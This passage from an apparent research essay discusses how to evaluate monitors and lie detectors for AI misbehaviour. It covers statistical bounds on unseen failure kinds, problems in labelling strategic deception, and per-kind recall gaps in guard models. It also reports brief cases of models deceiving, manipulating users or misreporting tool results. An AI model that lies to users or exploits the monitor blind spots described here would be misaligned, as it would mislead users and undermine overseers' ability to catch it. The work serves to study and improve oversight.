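For seven kinds, 0.05^(1/7) is about 0.65, so the bound is about 35%. A monitor could therefore catch all seven and still miss a third of all kinds.

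| Kinds tested, all detected | 95% upper bound on the share of kinds missed |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss among seven kinds raises the bound to 52%. Similarity between kinds also weakens the evidence. If the seven include two pairs so similar that the monitor always catches both members of a pair or neither, only five results are independent, and the bound is 45% even if the monitor catches all seven.

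Testers have to define "detects" before running the test because results can fall close to the cutoff. The MOOD guard model caught 49.9% of the extremely sycophantic replies, so with a 50% cutoff, it needed to catch two or three more of the 2,203 conversations to count as detecting that kind of failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tested kinds are a random draw from all the kinds that will occur. But researchers can only test kinds they can imagine, and testing more of those doesn't measure how well the monitor detects the rest. Suppose researchers could have imagined half of all future kinds. A monitor that detects 59 of 59 imagined kinds probably misses at most 5% of that half, but it could miss all of the other half, so the upper bound on its overall miss rate is above 50%.

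Testing a monitor on past failures that surprised developers helps a little. For example, Feng and colleagues based their controlling replies on a 2023 incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife. Such failures are probably a better sample of future surprises than a brainstormed list. But the sample includes only failures that somebody noticed, and the well-known ones are likely to appear in pretraining text.

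### Is the model really deceiving anyone?

So far we have assumed that researchers know which test cases are bad. They can check code for security holes, but deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and intends. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a deception detector. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal.

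One difficulty is telling strategic deception from a learned reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then run out and play. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, reflex is the more likely explanation. Likewise, a language model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may just have learned to give wrong answers when it sees the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

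Role-play causes a similar problem. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as the role required but also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications. This matters for the lie detectors in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* because Hopkins and colleagues took their factual lies and role-play scenarios from MASK.

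Some apparent lies are failed attempts to follow instructions. In an early version of one Liars' Bench test, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help build a weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to deceive the user would be very unlikely to add that explanation.

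A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a contradiction between two answers isn't always a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, and it almost always dropped its MASK roles when told to stop role-playing. If Gemini came to believe it was Qwen, it was honest when it said so.

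Wrong labels can raise or lower a monitor's score. If a test counts role-play, or a statement the model believed, as misbehavior, a good monitor loses points for passing it, while a poor one can gain points by flagging it.

### What belief checks can establish

One reply is to look for statements the model knows are false, whatever its intentions. Smith and colleagues think this could be promising because such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and it is unclear whether what a model says while playing a role counts as a falsehood.

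Another way to label deception is to rely on the model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt, and Smith and colleagues accept this method for current models. However, every lie in the resulting test set comes with a written admission. A test on those lies can't distinguish a monitor that detects deception from one that detects admissions, and it doesn't measure how well a monitor catches models that deceive without writing down their plans.

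Cooney and colleagues also checked whether their model organisms' hidden beliefs affected how they handled new tasks. This can provide good evidence that a model has learned more than a memorized denial. It can also expose weak organisms, such as an older one that was trained to believe its user was female but assumed the user was male in 23% of the new tasks.

Such checks can't prove that the belief was active when the model lied. Written reasoning is even weaker evidence if researchers trained the model on it, as they did with these organisms, because the model may have learned to produce the reasoning as a reflex too. A check can also change the model's beliefs. Starting the model's answer with "The answer is" probably doesn't, but supplying part of the answer may give it a new belief.

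Building the test set is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Lies that no available method can expose never enter the test set, so recall is probably higher on verified lies than on all lies.

For many monitors, it is best to set aside the question of what the model believed. An assistant that reports a failed function call as a success has misinformed the user whatever it believed, and anyone can verify this from the transcript. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that developers can measure and reduce sycophancy without settling whether the model meant to deceive. They are also optimistic about studying agents, whose actions can contradict their words.

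Belief matters much more if a developer wants to use a lie detector to show that a model has no hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues consider current detectors far too unreliable for that, though possibly useful as one auditing tool among several. Smith and colleagues don't rule out that detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic deception, but they argue that nobody can currently test this.

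### What to report about a monitor

A single average leaves out most of what a developer needs to know about how a monitor handles unseen kinds of misbehavior. A useful test report would include at least the five items below, illustrated here with the Gemma 2 9B guard model that Feng and colleagues combined with two out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Kinds in training | Mostly objectionable answers to objectionable questions; pretraining data not controlled |
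| Recall on each unseen kind | Controlling replies 89.7%, jailbreaks 70.0%, sycophancy 59.9%, scheming 51.4%, hidden tool calls 2.2%, missing-tool deception 0.7%, insecure code 0.6% |
| Worst unseen kind | Insecure code, 0.6% |
| Source of the threshold | 2,160 familiar safe conversations, with 1% flagged |
| False alarms on unfamiliar harmless traffic | 97.8% of safe conversations in Swahili |

Test results should separately report the detection rate for the kind of case the monitor handles worst, because an average can hide a complete failure. In Fomin's tests, the commercial detector ProtectAI Guard v2 caught all the attempts to extract a password and 73.6% of the jailbreaks but none of the direct harmful requests. It was built to detect prompt injection, so its makers may not be surprised, but a customer who saw only an average wouldn't know that it missed every direct harmful request.

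The report should state how many conversations the threshold is based on. With only 2,160, the true false positive rate on similar traffic could plausibly be from 0.6% to 1.5%. The report should also say whether anyone adjusted the threshold or other settings after seeing results on the unseen kinds.

The harmless traffic should include conversations that resemble the unseen kinds of misbehavior, such as secure code alongside the insecure code. Fomin gave a small Llama model the role of a security analyst and asked it to find malicious instructions hidden in emails and other documents. It caught 93% of them but also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from one of the datasets.
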